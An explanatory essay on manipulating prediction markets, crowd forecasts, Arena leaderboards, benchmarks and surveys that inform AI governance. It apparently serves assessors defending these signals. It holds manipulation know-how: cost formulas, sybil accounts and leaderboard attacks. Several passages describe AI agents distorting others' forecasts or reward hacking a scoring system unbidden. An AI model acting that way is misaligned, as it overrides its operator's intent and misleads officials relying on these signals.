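# AI agents and the manipulation of forecasts, leaderboards and surveys used in governance

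## The signals and the ways they can be distorted

Governments, companies and newspapers often judge risks, including those of AI, by aggregated signals, which are figures or rankings computed from the contributions of many people or machines. Examples include market prices, median forecasts, leaderboard ranks and survey results. These signals are quick and public, and they have often been accurate. Most also accept contributions from almost anyone, so a person who would gain from a different result can usually help produce it.

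### Five kinds of signal

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 37 cents is read as a 37% chance. Polymarket, one of the two best-known prediction markets, lets people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of December 2026. Orrery's tracking page *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed a "yes" share for Elon Musk's company xAI at 3 cents on 29 July 2026.

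Polymarket takes its displayed price from an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The price is the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those are 34 and 40 cents, the site shows 37%, even if nobody has traded at that price. (If the gap exceeds ten cents, the site shows the last trade instead.) Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that sells "yes" and "no" shares from its own stock. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains that each purchase of "yes" shares leaves fewer in that stock and so raises their price. On both sites, a trader's influence depends on how much money they trade and on the market's liquidity, meaning how much money must change hands to move the price by a given amount. A displayed percentage can reflect very little money. Struct's *Will Amazon have the best AI model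 at the end of December*, a page that copied Polymarket's figures, listed $812 of trading from 23 traders for the Amazon part of Polymarket's AI market.

Metaculus collects forecasts without requiring a stake. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability, and accurate forecasters earn scores, medals and sometimes prize money. Its question on when artificial general intelligence will arrive is among its most cited, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. The headline figure is a median, or middle value, that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus help page gives a simple example. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins at 20%, and the median falls to 60%. Bailey then withdraws, and it falls to 50%. If Cedar had joined at 1% instead of 20%, the median would still have fallen to 60%, so the more extreme forecast would have had no extra effect.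 But if a second account had also entered 20% while Bailey's forecast still stood, the median would have fallen to 40%. By default, Metaculus excludes bots from the calculation, and it hides the crowd's figure for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones.

Arena, formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, two models answer under hidden names, and the user picks the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry, similar to the one behind chess ratings, finds the scores that best fit all the wins and losses, and Arena ranks the models by score. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on hidden models count, and users may cast as many as they like. Because the scores are fitted together, a vote between two models can change the rank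 of a third. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) develops several attacks that exploit this.

In an automated benchmark, a program gives a model a set of tasks, checks each answer against a key or a recorded outcome, and combines the results into a score. There are no voters, so all the contributions come from the system being tested. FutureEval, one such benchmark, ranks major AI models by their forecasts on most of the open questions on Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes its scale, which sets OpenAI's older model GPT-4o at zero and also includes professional forecasters. The answers are not yet known when the models make their forecasts, which prevents the common cheat of getting them in advance.

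A survey puts questions to a sample of people, usually weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population, and reports a share or a median. The wording of a question can strongly affect the result. Before the 2024 American election, some pollsters asked people whom their neighbours would vote for instead of whom they would vote for themselves, and Donald Trump did better on that question, The Block reported. Surveys of experts work the same way, except that someone has to decide who counts as an expert. Opinion polls often have no right answer to check against, and respondents build no track record, which is how Metaculus distinguishes polls from its own questions. Respondents also face no penalty for a careless or false answer.

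### What counts as manipulation

A contribution is manipulation if its purpose is to change the signal, or what others do because of it, rather than to report a belief or measure an ability. Even a truthful contribution can meet this definition. In a simulation on stored Arena votes, Fleisig and colleagues added contests in languages where a chosen model happened to do well, and kept the real voters' sincere verdicts. One model rose from 38th place to 23rd when they added prompts in Croatian. A person who did this on the live site would be manipulating it, because they would be choosing the questions for their effect on the ranking.

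Financial law defines manipulation more narrowly. *Market manipulation*, a page by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists giving false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, holding a price at an artificial level, and feeding false inputs into a benchmark, which in finance means a reference rate. These rules concern financial instruments, so they would not apply to a false answer in a survey on AI risk, though that can also mislead a ministry.

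Crowd forecasts can also be wrong because of honest error. Metaculus explains that individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a crowd, provided the whole group is not biased in the same way. If most forecasters have read the same mistaken report, the median will be wrong even though nobody manipulated it.

Insider trading is harder to separate from manipulation, because the same bet can be either. The American derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), issued an advisory on insider trading in February 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*, a trade may be unlawful if the trader can influence the event, or holds confidential information and breaches a duty of trust by using it. An employee of an AI company who bets on next month's leaderboard after seeing an unreleased model's results would clearly fall into the second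 category. The bet wrongs the employer and the people on the other side of it, but probably makes the price more accurate. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) treats the resulting trade-off as central, since regulators want to stop the misuse of confidential data without discouraging the legitimate research that makes prices informative. A politician who bets on their own victory is engaged in insider trading if the aim is to profit from a private poll, but in manipulation if the aim is to look like a winner. Rasooly and Rozzi note that politicians have fairly often placed such bets to look like winners.

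Developers can also optimise a model for a test. Training it heavily on the kind of question a benchmark contains will raise its score, and usually its ability to answer such questions. The score is then accurate for the test but a poor guide to anything else. This becomes manipulation when the answers no longer measure even that narrow ability, for instance because the model has found the answer key. Getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task is usually called reward hacking.

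The definition is hardest to apply to a rich trader who sincerely believes an unpopular forecast. In October 2024 four Polymarket accounts bought bets on a Trump victory so steadily that they raised the displayed odds. All four had drawn their money from the same cryptocurrency exchange, according to To Vima's *The Trump Betting Whale Speaks Out*. Their owner was a Frenchman who called himself Théo. Many people feared that the bets were meant to sway voters. "My intent is just making money," he said in an interview that Fortune (2024) quoted. Polymarket investigated and found that he was a wealthy man confident of a Trump win who had no intent to manipulate, as The Daily Beast reported. After the election the analysis firm Chainalysis traced nine accounts to him and a profit of nearly $79 million, according to The Block.

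Polymarket's verdict should be discounted somewhat, since the company had an interest in finding that its prices had not been manipulated. Théo's profit is also weak evidence, because he would have won the same amount if he had bought only to influence voters. Better evidence is that he had noticed the neighbour polls and paid for one of his own to check them, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to move the odds. On balance, he was trading on a belief in a live market, not manipulating it.

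*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with one very rich bettor, a "whale", whose estimate of the candidates' chances is biased. The simulated bettors follow a few fixed equations and are not AI agents in the modern sense. The whale shifted the price in proportion to its share of the market's money, and the shift lasted longer when other bettors copied the price or were slow to learn. Despite the paper's title, such a whale may not be manipulating the market, since it can sincerely believe its biased estimate. When one trader dominates a market, the price mainly reflects that trader's opinion, whether or not the trader means to distort it. Intent matters for deciding whether to punish the trader, but anyone relying on the price should first ask how much of it comes from a single source.

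### Four points of attack

A manipulator can influence the contributions, the number of contributors, the information contributors read, or the source that settles or scores the result.

An obvious way to distort these signals is to submit a bet, vote or survey answer that does not reflect what its author thinks. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 live Manifold markets, pushing the price up by five percentage points in some, down by five in others, and leaving the rest alone for comparison. Later traders partly reversed the changes, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Most Manifold users were playing for reputation and for winnings they could give to charity, which might make them slow to correct a wrong price. But a follow-up in markets using a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

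Posing as many independent participants is called a sybil attack. It is most powerful where a signal counts participants, as the example of Cedar's second account suggests. In a market, nine accounts with one man's money move the price no further than one account would, but they hide the fact that only one man is buying. In NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026), Shana Bautista, who leads investigations at Polymarket, said her team would look for several new accounts trading in short bursts from the same device. Metaculus's competition rules disqualify anyone who enters twice, and forbid using extra email addresses, identities or devices to get around the limit. On a leaderboard, a manipulator can also add copies of a model. When Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of one carefully chosen model to their stored Arena data, a different model climbed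 from 19th place to 4th.

A person can run such accounts by hand, and a simple script can repeat fixed steps across hundreds of them. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser, an account or a trading interface. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it the task. Many agents have legitimate uses. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus offered $58,000 in prizes for bots that forecast without human involvement. Each bot had to publish its reasoning beside every forecast, and each user could enter only one bot for prizes. The same skills would let an agent read an unfamiliar question and write a new, plausible argument for a wrong answer, which a simple script cannot do. An agent told only to get the highest score may also exploit the scoring without being asked to, if that is the easiest way.

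False information can distort a signal even when every contributor is honest. Théo's bets rested partly on polls, and a forged poll would have affected the price through the sincere trades of anyone who believed it. Signals also influence one another, since forecasters look at market prices and traders look at leaderboards. This can protect a signal. Rasooly and Rozzi found prices harder to shift where another platform ran the same market, because traders then had an outside estimate. However, this also gives manipulators a reason to attack the outside estimate.

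Finally, the settlement source is the outside record that decides who wins a bet. According to the rules that Struct copied, Polymarket's market on the best AI model uses the Arena leaderboard as it stands at noon, New York time, on 31 December 2026. Free votes on Arena will therefore decide who gets money on Polymarket. A similar market pays out if OpenAI has a top-ranked model before 2027. Its rules, as they appear in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, forbid trading by employees of the source and by people with important non-public information, but ordinary Arena voters belong to neither group.

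Traders have already attacked a different settlement source on a live system. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket bet on whether Bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. Some holders of the bet evidently traded Bitcoin in the final ten seconds to push its price past the level that decided the outcome. The study attributes $8.2 million of gains over two months to 821 wallets. It identified them by their profits, without direct evidence of intent, and a wallet does not show whether a person, a script or an AI agent controls it. American law requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", which seems hard to reconcile with a bet settled by an outside number at a single instant.

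### The order of an assessor's work

Someone deciding how far to trust one of these numbers should first ask who reads it and whether it has a decision threshold, a value at which an institution changes what it does. A prediction market with 23 traders offers little to win by betting, but if a minister quotes its price, moving that price may be worth far more than any bet could pay.

After considering the possible gain, the assessor can estimate what a manipulator would have to spend or risk to distort the signal. The outlay is the money a manipulator must put up, and the expected loss is the part of it they can expect not to get back. These can differ widely. Théo put up tens of millions of dollars and got it all back with a profit. Where contributions are free, as on Arena or Metaculus, a manipulator needs accounts and time, and risks exclusion.

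The signs to look for depend on the most likely route of manipulation, so that route should be identified first. On a market, one sign is reversion, the share of a forced price change that later trading reverses. In the Bitcoin case, Dai and colleagues found that about a quarter of the last-second movement disappeared within ten seconds when the bet was close to even, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted. For a crowd forecast, shared devices and copied reasoning are more telling signs.

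Each safeguard protects against a particular kind of attack, and most have drawbacks. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the five-minute bet on an average price, soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, and last-second attempts to push the price largely stopped. Averaging would not stop one person from using nine accounts.

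## Tracing a signal to a decision and to those who gain

Officials see many numbers that never change what they do, so an assessor needs evidence that a signal affects decisions before considering who might distort it. The best evidence is a written rule that ties an action to a value of the signal, which makes the signal a formal trigger. A signal that officials name among their reasons is cited evidence, and one they only see along with much else is background reading. Where no rule exists, an assessor can ask officials whether a number ten points higher or lower would have changed their decision.

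Statistics are a poor substitute for asking officials whether they relied on a price. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, point out that a price influences what officials do and is itself influenced by what traders expect them to do. A study that ignores this may find only a weak link between the price and the officials' actions, even if they rely on the price heavily.

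### Where governments use these signals

The best-documented case is a prediction market that American intelligence agencies ran on their classified network from 2010 to 2020, where about 4,300 people traded points instead of money. Its forecasts proved more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals about what happened to the forecasts. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market. Sixty percent of the interviewees attributed this to bureaucratic politics, and 56% to a lack of interest in probabilities. Most interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects, so they were probably more likely than their colleagues to notice such citations.

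Even so, some participants with security clearances gamed the live system. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) quotes an interview with an official who recalled "a fair amount of gaming going on" in a classified version, probably this market. The official did not say what the participants did, but since they were competing for points, they were more likely trying to raise their scores than to change policy.

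American intelligence reports also often express probabilities in words. Under standards from 2015, "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%. A false rise from 53% to 57% could therefore change the word, even though a larger one from 60% to 75% would not. An assessor should look for informal thresholds like this one as well as written triggers.

Britain's Cosmic Bazaar is a forecasting tournament for government staff. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that China will invade Taiwan by a given date. By April 2021 about 1,300 forecasters had taken part, and the only reward for accuracy was a place in a ranking. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) sought a supplier of crowd-forecasting software for "high priority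 questions related to analysis and assessment". This suggests that the forecasts serve as background reading for analysts, or at most as cited evidence. There is no public sign that any probability on the platform obliges a minister to act.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly INFER, was the main American counterpart, and members of the public could join. According to RAND's archive of the programme, 3,433 forecasters submitted 200,901 forecasts before it closed. INFER listed early warning, risk assessment and the allocation of resources among its aims, but the uses that RAND (2024) reported in a review of the programme's impact were more modest. Researchers studying China's chip industry compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's own analysts, and expected the results to inform policy proposals. A government client used other forecasts to make decision-makers more aware of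 unlikely but serious events. RAND did not report any decision that the forecasts had changed, though it would have had good reason to report one.

Crowd forecasts could become more influential without a formal trigger. Nearly all the officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed wanted analysts who disagreed with the crowd to explain why. Such a rule would make the crowd's number the default, and an analyst short of time might accept it.

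The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a formal trigger. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose a "systemic risk", and its Annex XIII lists what the European Commission must consider when it designates one. Benchmark results are on the list, but they are cited evidence because no particular score decides the designation. User numbers have a decision threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. This threshold applies to only one criterion, and designation still depends on a wider judgement. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra duties would gain from a lower benchmark score or a smaller user count, although it would want a high score on a public leaderboard.

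The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts writes for governments, uses benchmark scores as evidence of what AI can do but makes no policy recommendations. Economists at the Federal Reserve have done research comparing odds on the prediction market Kalshi with other forecasts of interest rates and inflation, but no central bank is known to set interest rates by such odds. No government is known to have tied an action to a crowd forecast.

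### The Policy Analysis Market

The American government once came close to opening a public prediction market for policy. In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding a programme, later named FutureMAP, whose best-known project was the Policy Analysis Market. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, describes the plans in an online archive, *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have bet on military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

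On 28 July 2003 two senators complained that the market would let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The defence secretary cancelled the programme the next morning, before public trading began. DARPA's official announcement, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), gave other reasons. The agency's director asked whether adversaries could manipulate such markets, and whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom Rasooly and Rozzi quote, warned that manipulating a market with few participants could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".

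Hanson replied that the senators' accusation was false and that nobody in Congress had asked the team whether it was true. Rasooly and Rozzi agree that traders could not have bet on where or when terrorists would strike. But the project's own website had made the misunderstanding easy, because a sample screen showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as possible subjects. The team had studied manipulation in laboratory experiments from the start. Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea later argued that manipulators can even make a market more accurate, because they tend to lose money to better-informed traders, which gives those traders more reason to do research.

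This argument depends on informed traders being able to bet enough to correct a false price. The designers had budgeted $50,000 to subsidise trading in about a hundred basic markets, about $500 each, and had limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. The limit would have restrained both manipulators and anyone trying to undo the manipulation. The market never opened, so nobody found out which effect was larger. The fear of manipulation probably contributed little to the cancellation, since it had been a common objection from the beginning and DARPA had already told researchers that the markets must be able to withstand manipulation.

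### Profiting from the decision

A manipulator usually sells at a worse price than they paid, because their buying pushes the price up and their selling pushes it back down. This changes if somebody bases a decision on the price. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, analysed this in a mathematical model of a company whose managers look at its share price before deciding whether to invest.

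Suppose a project is equally likely to gain $100 million or lose $80 million (the figures are invented). On average it gains $10 million, so the managers would go ahead if they learned nothing more. A trader who knows nothing about the project sells borrowed shares, planning to buy them back later, and then sells more to drive the price down. The managers cannot tell this selling from selling by someone with bad news, so they conclude that the project will probably fail and cancel it. The company loses an opportunity worth $10 million on average, so its shares are worth less and the trader can buy them back cheaply.

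The trader also profits from knowing that the shares were overpriced. The original price included some value for the chance that well-informed trading would guide the managers to the right decision, but the trader knows that their own sales contain no information.

The scheme works only if the selling stops the project. That is more likely if the project's expected profit is small, its outcome is very uncertain, or the managers expect to learn a lot from the market. When the price influences the managers strongly enough, every equilibrium of the model includes manipulation. False buying is not similarly profitable, because it leads the company into a bad investment, which reduces the value of the buyer's own shares.

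A bet on a harmful event may not have this protection. Suppose a regulator inspects AI companies whenever a market puts the chance of a serious accident above 20%, and inspections make accidents less likely. Someone who already held many "no" shares could buy a smaller number of "yes" shares to push the price past 20%, then profit when the inspections reduced the risk. Someone with many "yes" shares could gain by keeping the price below 20%. An assessor therefore needs to know how the action would affect the bet, and cannot assume that only sellers are a concern.

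Even when no one is manipulating it, a price can become harder to interpret once people expect an institution to act on it. Bond and colleagues give the example of a company's board that wants to replace a bad chief executive. A middling share price may mean that the chief executive is adequate, or that they are bad and traders expect the board to replace them.

The same could happen to the regulator. Say that the risk of an accident is 40% if it does nothing and 10% if it intervenes. If traders expect it to intervene, they will price the bet at 10%, as they would if the industry were that safe without intervention. If the regulator then takes that price as a reason not to intervene, the risk will be 40%.

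The regulator can resolve this with its own information. The price leaves only two possibilities, and even a rough inspection might show which is true. In the model of Bond and colleagues, a decision-maker with fairly precise information can learn the rest from the market. One with moderately precise information may intervene too often or too rarely, and one with poor information cannot rely on the price at all. A market price is therefore least useful to an institution that wants to replace its own inspectors with it. Bond and colleagues also suggest a second market, on whether the institution will act. If that market put the chance of intervention at 95%, the regulator would know that the low accident price depended on intervention.

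Governments that act on market prices may also discourage the traders who make those prices accurate. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, conclude that speculators may have less incentive to trade on what they know if a government uses the price to decide whether to intervene. For example, a trader who sells shares in a weak bank could lose money if the falling price prompts a rescue. DARPA's director had raised a similar worry about a market whose prices the authorities would use to stop attacks.

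### When the market chooses the policy

Hanson's planned bets on troop withdrawals were close to a decision market, in which traders predict how each option would turn out and the institution picks the option with the best predicted outcome. Nobody can check the predictions for the rejected options, so the market cancels those bets and returns the money.

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that this can reward dishonesty even in a trader who does not care which option wins. Suppose a ministry will adopt whichever of two safety policies has the higher predicted chance of success. The market puts policy A at 40% and policy B at 68%. The last trader before the decision knows the true chances are 65% for A and 70% for B, and moving either price by one percentage point takes 40 shares.

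If the trader corrects both prices, the ministry adopts B, and the trader can expect to make only about 80 cents because the price of B was already nearly right. But if the trader pushes B down to 60% and raises A to 65%, the ministry adopts A, the worse policy, and the trader can expect to make about $125 from having bought A cheaply. The false bet against B costs the trader nothing, because the market refunds it.

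*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proposes a remedy in which the institution gives every option some chance of selection and pays more on options it was unlikely to choose. If an option has a 1% chance, bets on it pay 100 times as much when it is chosen. The expected reward for correcting a price is then the same whatever the institution is likely to do. However, a ministry would sometimes have to adopt a policy it thought worse, which would be hard to defend in public. The remedy also doesn't address traders with an outside interest, such as a company whose product policy B would ban.

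### Comparing the gain with the cost

An assessor can combine these considerations in a simple test:

*Expected net gain = change in the chance of the decision × value of the decision to the manipulator − cost*

The cost of manipulation should include the expected loss on any bets (not the full amount staked), the accounts and labour, and the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage it would cause.

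A hypothetical developer would lose $50 million if a ministry delayed its next model. The ministry follows a public forecast of AI accidents, which the developer could push down at an expected loss of $100,000. Doing so would also carry a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the developer $30 million in fines and lost business. Its total expected cost would therefore be $3.1 million. The table shows how the result depends on what the ministry does with the forecast. All the figures are invented.

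| How the ministry uses the forecast | Fall in the chance of a delay | Expected gain | Expected net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Formal trigger | 40 percentage points | $20 million | $16.9 million |
| Cited evidence | 2 percentage points | $1 million | −$2.1 million |
| Background reading | 0.1 percentage points | $50,000 | −$3.05 million |

The developer breaks even if it can reduce the chance of a delay by 6.2 percentage points. Making the forecast ten times as expensive to move would add only $900,000 to the developer's cost and would not deter manipulation of a formal trigger. The risk of discovery matters more. Without it, the developer's cost would fall to $100,000, and it would gain $900,000 even where the forecast was only cited as evidence.

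The change in the probability of the decision is the hardest figure to estimate, so it is better to try a range of values than to rely on one. The test also identifies only who has a motive to cheat, and most companies and people with such a motive do not cheat.

Developers may want a high capability score to show customers and a low risk estimate to show regulators. Traders can gain from a bet even if no official ever sees the price. Campaigners may want a risk to look larger or smaller, and may think a cause they believe in justifies a false forecast. A foreign state might want a rival to overlook a threat or waste money on an imaginary one, and it could accept losses that would put off a trader.

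An AI agent told by its operator to maximise its forecasting rank may distort others' forecasts, even though the operator gains nothing and would have forbidden it. An assessor looking for someone who profits would miss this case, and should instead ask what the agent's score depends on and whether the agent can influence that.

### What AI agents make cheaper

Labour is the cost that AI agents most clearly reduce. A manipulator might run 200 accounts on an open forecasting platform and update each one ten times, with a short written argument every time. At 15 minutes per update, a person would need 500 hours, which would cost $15,000 at $30 an hour. If an agent could do each update for 20 cents, the work would cost $400. These figures are again invented.

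Written arguments used to offer some protection against manipulation because they took time to produce. Participants in RAND's programme wrote 183,752 rationales, nearly one for every forecast. An agent could now write convincing rationales, which a simple script could not have done.

Agents also make coordination easier and may reduce the risk of exposure. One operator can give 50 agents different personas and schedules without telling anyone else, whereas 50 paid helpers would need instructions, and any of them might talk to a journalist. However, agents running on the same model may leave similar traces.

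In the ministry example, saving $14,600 on labour would hardly matter, because exposure accounts for nearly all of the cost. The saving matters much more for small attacks on free platforms, where labour may previously have cost more than the result was worth. The absence of attacks on a platform in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that it is safe now.

An agent pays the same price for a share as a person would, and its operator has to supply the money. A skilled agent might trade somewhat better and so lose less, but it still has to put up the stake.

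Verified identities also remain scarce. An outsider cannot get log-ins to Cosmic Bazaar, which is for government staff, by running more agents. An official could still let an agent write their forecasts, but would have only one account. Platforms that accept any email address do not limit people to one account in this way.

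## What it costs to move a market price, and how long it stays moved

The amount a manipulator must stake depends on how the market sets prices. An automated market maker follows a fixed formula, so anyone who knows how many shares it holds can calculate the outlay and expected loss in advance. The cost is harder to predict with an order book, because it depends on offers that other traders can add or withdraw at any moment.

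### Prices from a formula

Manifold's market maker uses a general form of the constant-product rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi explain in their study. The market maker holds a stock of "yes" shares and a stock of "no" shares, and the price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total. When a trader spends $100 on "yes", the market maker adds 100 new shares of each kind to its stocks. Each pair costs a dollar to create because one "yes" and one "no" together always pay one dollar. The market maker then gives the trader enough "yes" shares to bring the product of the two stocks back to its earlier value.

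Suppose the program starts with 1,000 shares of each kind, so the product is one million and the price is 50%. A manipulator must spend about $105.50 to raise the price to 55%. This raises both stocks to 1,105.5. To restore the product, the program gives the manipulator 201 "yes" shares and keeps 904.5. The manipulator pays an average of 52.5 cents a share. If 50% was the right probability, the 201 shares will pay $100.50 on average, so the expected loss is only about $5.

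Larger pushes from the same starting point cost much more:

| New price | Outlay | "Yes" shares received | Expected loss if 50% was right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | $105.50 | 201 | $5 |
| 60% | $225 | 408 | $21 |
| 75% | $732 | 1,155 | $155 |
| 90% | $2,000 | 2,667 | $667 |

Going from a five-point push to a ten-point push roughly doubles the outlay but quadruples the expected loss, so a small distortion loses very little compared with the money it ties up. The amounts grow in proportion to the market maker's stock. If it held 10,000 shares of each kind, every figure in the table would be ten times as large.

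The manipulator's expected loss is also the most that other people can expect to earn by undoing the push. If an informed trader buys "no" shares until the price is back at 50%, the program has its original stock again and has neither gained nor lost, so the manipulator's $5 has gone to the informed trader.

Hanson, who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, invented another formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. The market's sponsor chooses a number, b, that fixes the liquidity. A trader who raises the price from p0 to p1 pays

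*Outlay = b × ln((1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p1))*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If p0 was the right probability, the trader can expect to lose

*Expected loss = b × (p0 × ln(p0 ÷ p1) + (1 − p0) × ln((1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p1)))*

The factor multiplying b is the relative entropy of p0 with respect to p1, a standard measure of how badly the probability p1 describes an event whose real chance is p0.

With b at 1,000, raising a price from 10% to 30% takes about $251 and buys 1,350 shares. If the event's true chance is 10%, those shares are worth $135 on average, so the trader's expected loss is about $116. That is nearly half the money spent, compared with a twentieth in the five-point example. The proportion is higher because the push is bigger and because shares in an unlikely event usually pay nothing.

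High liquidity costs the sponsor money. In a yes-or-no market that opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose up to b × ln 2, or about 69% of b. The planners of the Policy Analysis Market had about $500 for each basic market, enough to cover a b of about 720 on such a question. With that b, someone could have pushed the price from 50% to 60% with $161, at an expected loss of about $15.

### Prices from standing offers

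Polymarket and Kalshi use order books. In an invented example, a share is worth 40 cents, and other traders are offering 200 shares at 41 cents, 300 at 43 cents and 500 at 46 cents, with the next offer at 50 cents. Somebody who buys all 1,000 pays $441 for shares worth $400, and the lowest remaining offer is 50 cents. But if sellers post new offers at 41 cents a minute later, the buyer has to buy those too or let the price fall.

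An order can also shift Polymarket's displayed midpoint before anyone has traded, so it helps to look at recent trades as well as the displayed percentage.

A large buyer can use up the cheap offers even in a famous market. In October 2024, one Polymarket bettor suffered "huge slippage", according to The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets*. Slippage is the gap between the price a buyer sees and the price they actually pay. Analysts at the data firm Kaiko judged that the market lacked liquidity, based on the amount of money in open bets.

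Most political markets see far less trading. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's US congressional elections, as they stood on 10 August. People had bet $133 million in total, but 87% of the markets had seen less than $10,000 of trading. In 69% of those small markets that had a current order book, $100 would have moved the price by five cents or more. This figure is calculated from standing offers, so it covers the immediate effect of a trade but not how other traders would have responded.

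Betting on these races also comes late. By the same point in 2024, people had placed only 8% of what they would eventually bet on that year's congressional elections. So prices are probably easiest to move months before a vote, when candidates are still looking for donors and endorsements.

A CNN presenter quoted Kalshi's odds on the next Speaker of the House from a market with only $16,000 of trading. Order books in markets of similar size suggested that a few hundred dollars could shift such odds by ten percentage points. In August 2026 the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews combined this story with a separate one in a headline about creating a front-runner on Polymarket for a few hundred dollars. The article, which cites Bloomberg, contains no such case.

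After Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, entered the 2026 race for governor of California, a Polymarket account called Fine-Tributary spent more than $44,000 betting that he would win. The price rose to 96%, making him the market's front-runner, while polls gave him about 4%. Other traders then bet against him and the price gradually fell, but the New York Post and the California Post had already reported a wave of support for him. The account name doesn't show whether its owner was a manipulator or an enthusiast, or whether a person, a script or an AI agent placed the orders. San José Spotlight reported that a larger Kalshi market on the same race, with $4 million of bets, put Mahan at 13% at one point in the campaign. That price was far below Polymarket's peak but still well above his polls.

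Whoever bought those shares could expect to lose most of the money. At an average price of 50 cents, for example, $44,000 would have bought 88,000 shares, worth about $3,500 at a 4% chance of winning. That is a terrible bet for a trader, but a rich supporter might accept the loss as cheap advertising. Ben Schiffrin of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned in Fortune (2026) that one large outside bet could make a candidate look like the front-runner.

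### Random bets on live markets

Cases like Mahan's are limited as evidence because nobody can know what the price would have done without the suspicious trade. Rasooly and Rozzi (2023) avoided this problem in *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* by randomly choosing which Manifold markets to push up, push down or leave alone. They registered the design at the outset, including the comparison between markets pushed up and markets pushed down. They planned for 849 markets but ended with 817 after finding that some did not meet the inclusion rules. Putting those markets back does not change the main results.

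The researchers bet only in markets where moving the price by five percentage points took no more than 200 units of Manifold's play currency, then worth $2. Adjusting for earlier differences, the average price immediately after the bets was 10 points higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. The gap had shrunk to about 7.5 points after a week (a 25% reversion), 6.9 after 30 days (31%) and 5.6 after 60 days (44%). A single bet of $2 or less was therefore still shifting the average market by nearly three points after 60 days.

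The 60-day figure is the least certain. The researchers decided to record prices then only after seeing how strong the effect was at 30 days, and the margin of error runs from about 3 to 8 points. The one-week result, which they had planned to focus on, is much more precise.

They also compared markets with different features. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect.

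| Feature | Gap after a week where it was high or present | Gap where it was low or absent | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.071 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.191 |

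Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant (p < 0.05). All five differences point the same way, but they aren't independent evidence, because a busy market tends to have more traders, more comments and more volume. The Metaculus comparison is imprecise, since only about 9% of the markets had a duplicate there. These features weren't assigned at random, so something else about the busy markets may have made them recover faster. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), later trading had undone only 37% of the push after a week.

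A simulation in the same study suggests why traders stop before fully reversing a push. It used the 1,000-share market maker described above and 11 simulated traders, whose beliefs were spaced evenly from 0% to 100%. After a push from 50% to 55%, the traders undid only about 40% of it before the price settled. They had limited money and disliked risk, so each bet only a limited amount against the new price. Larger groups of traders undid more of the push, but when traders adopted the market price as their own belief, they undid none of it.

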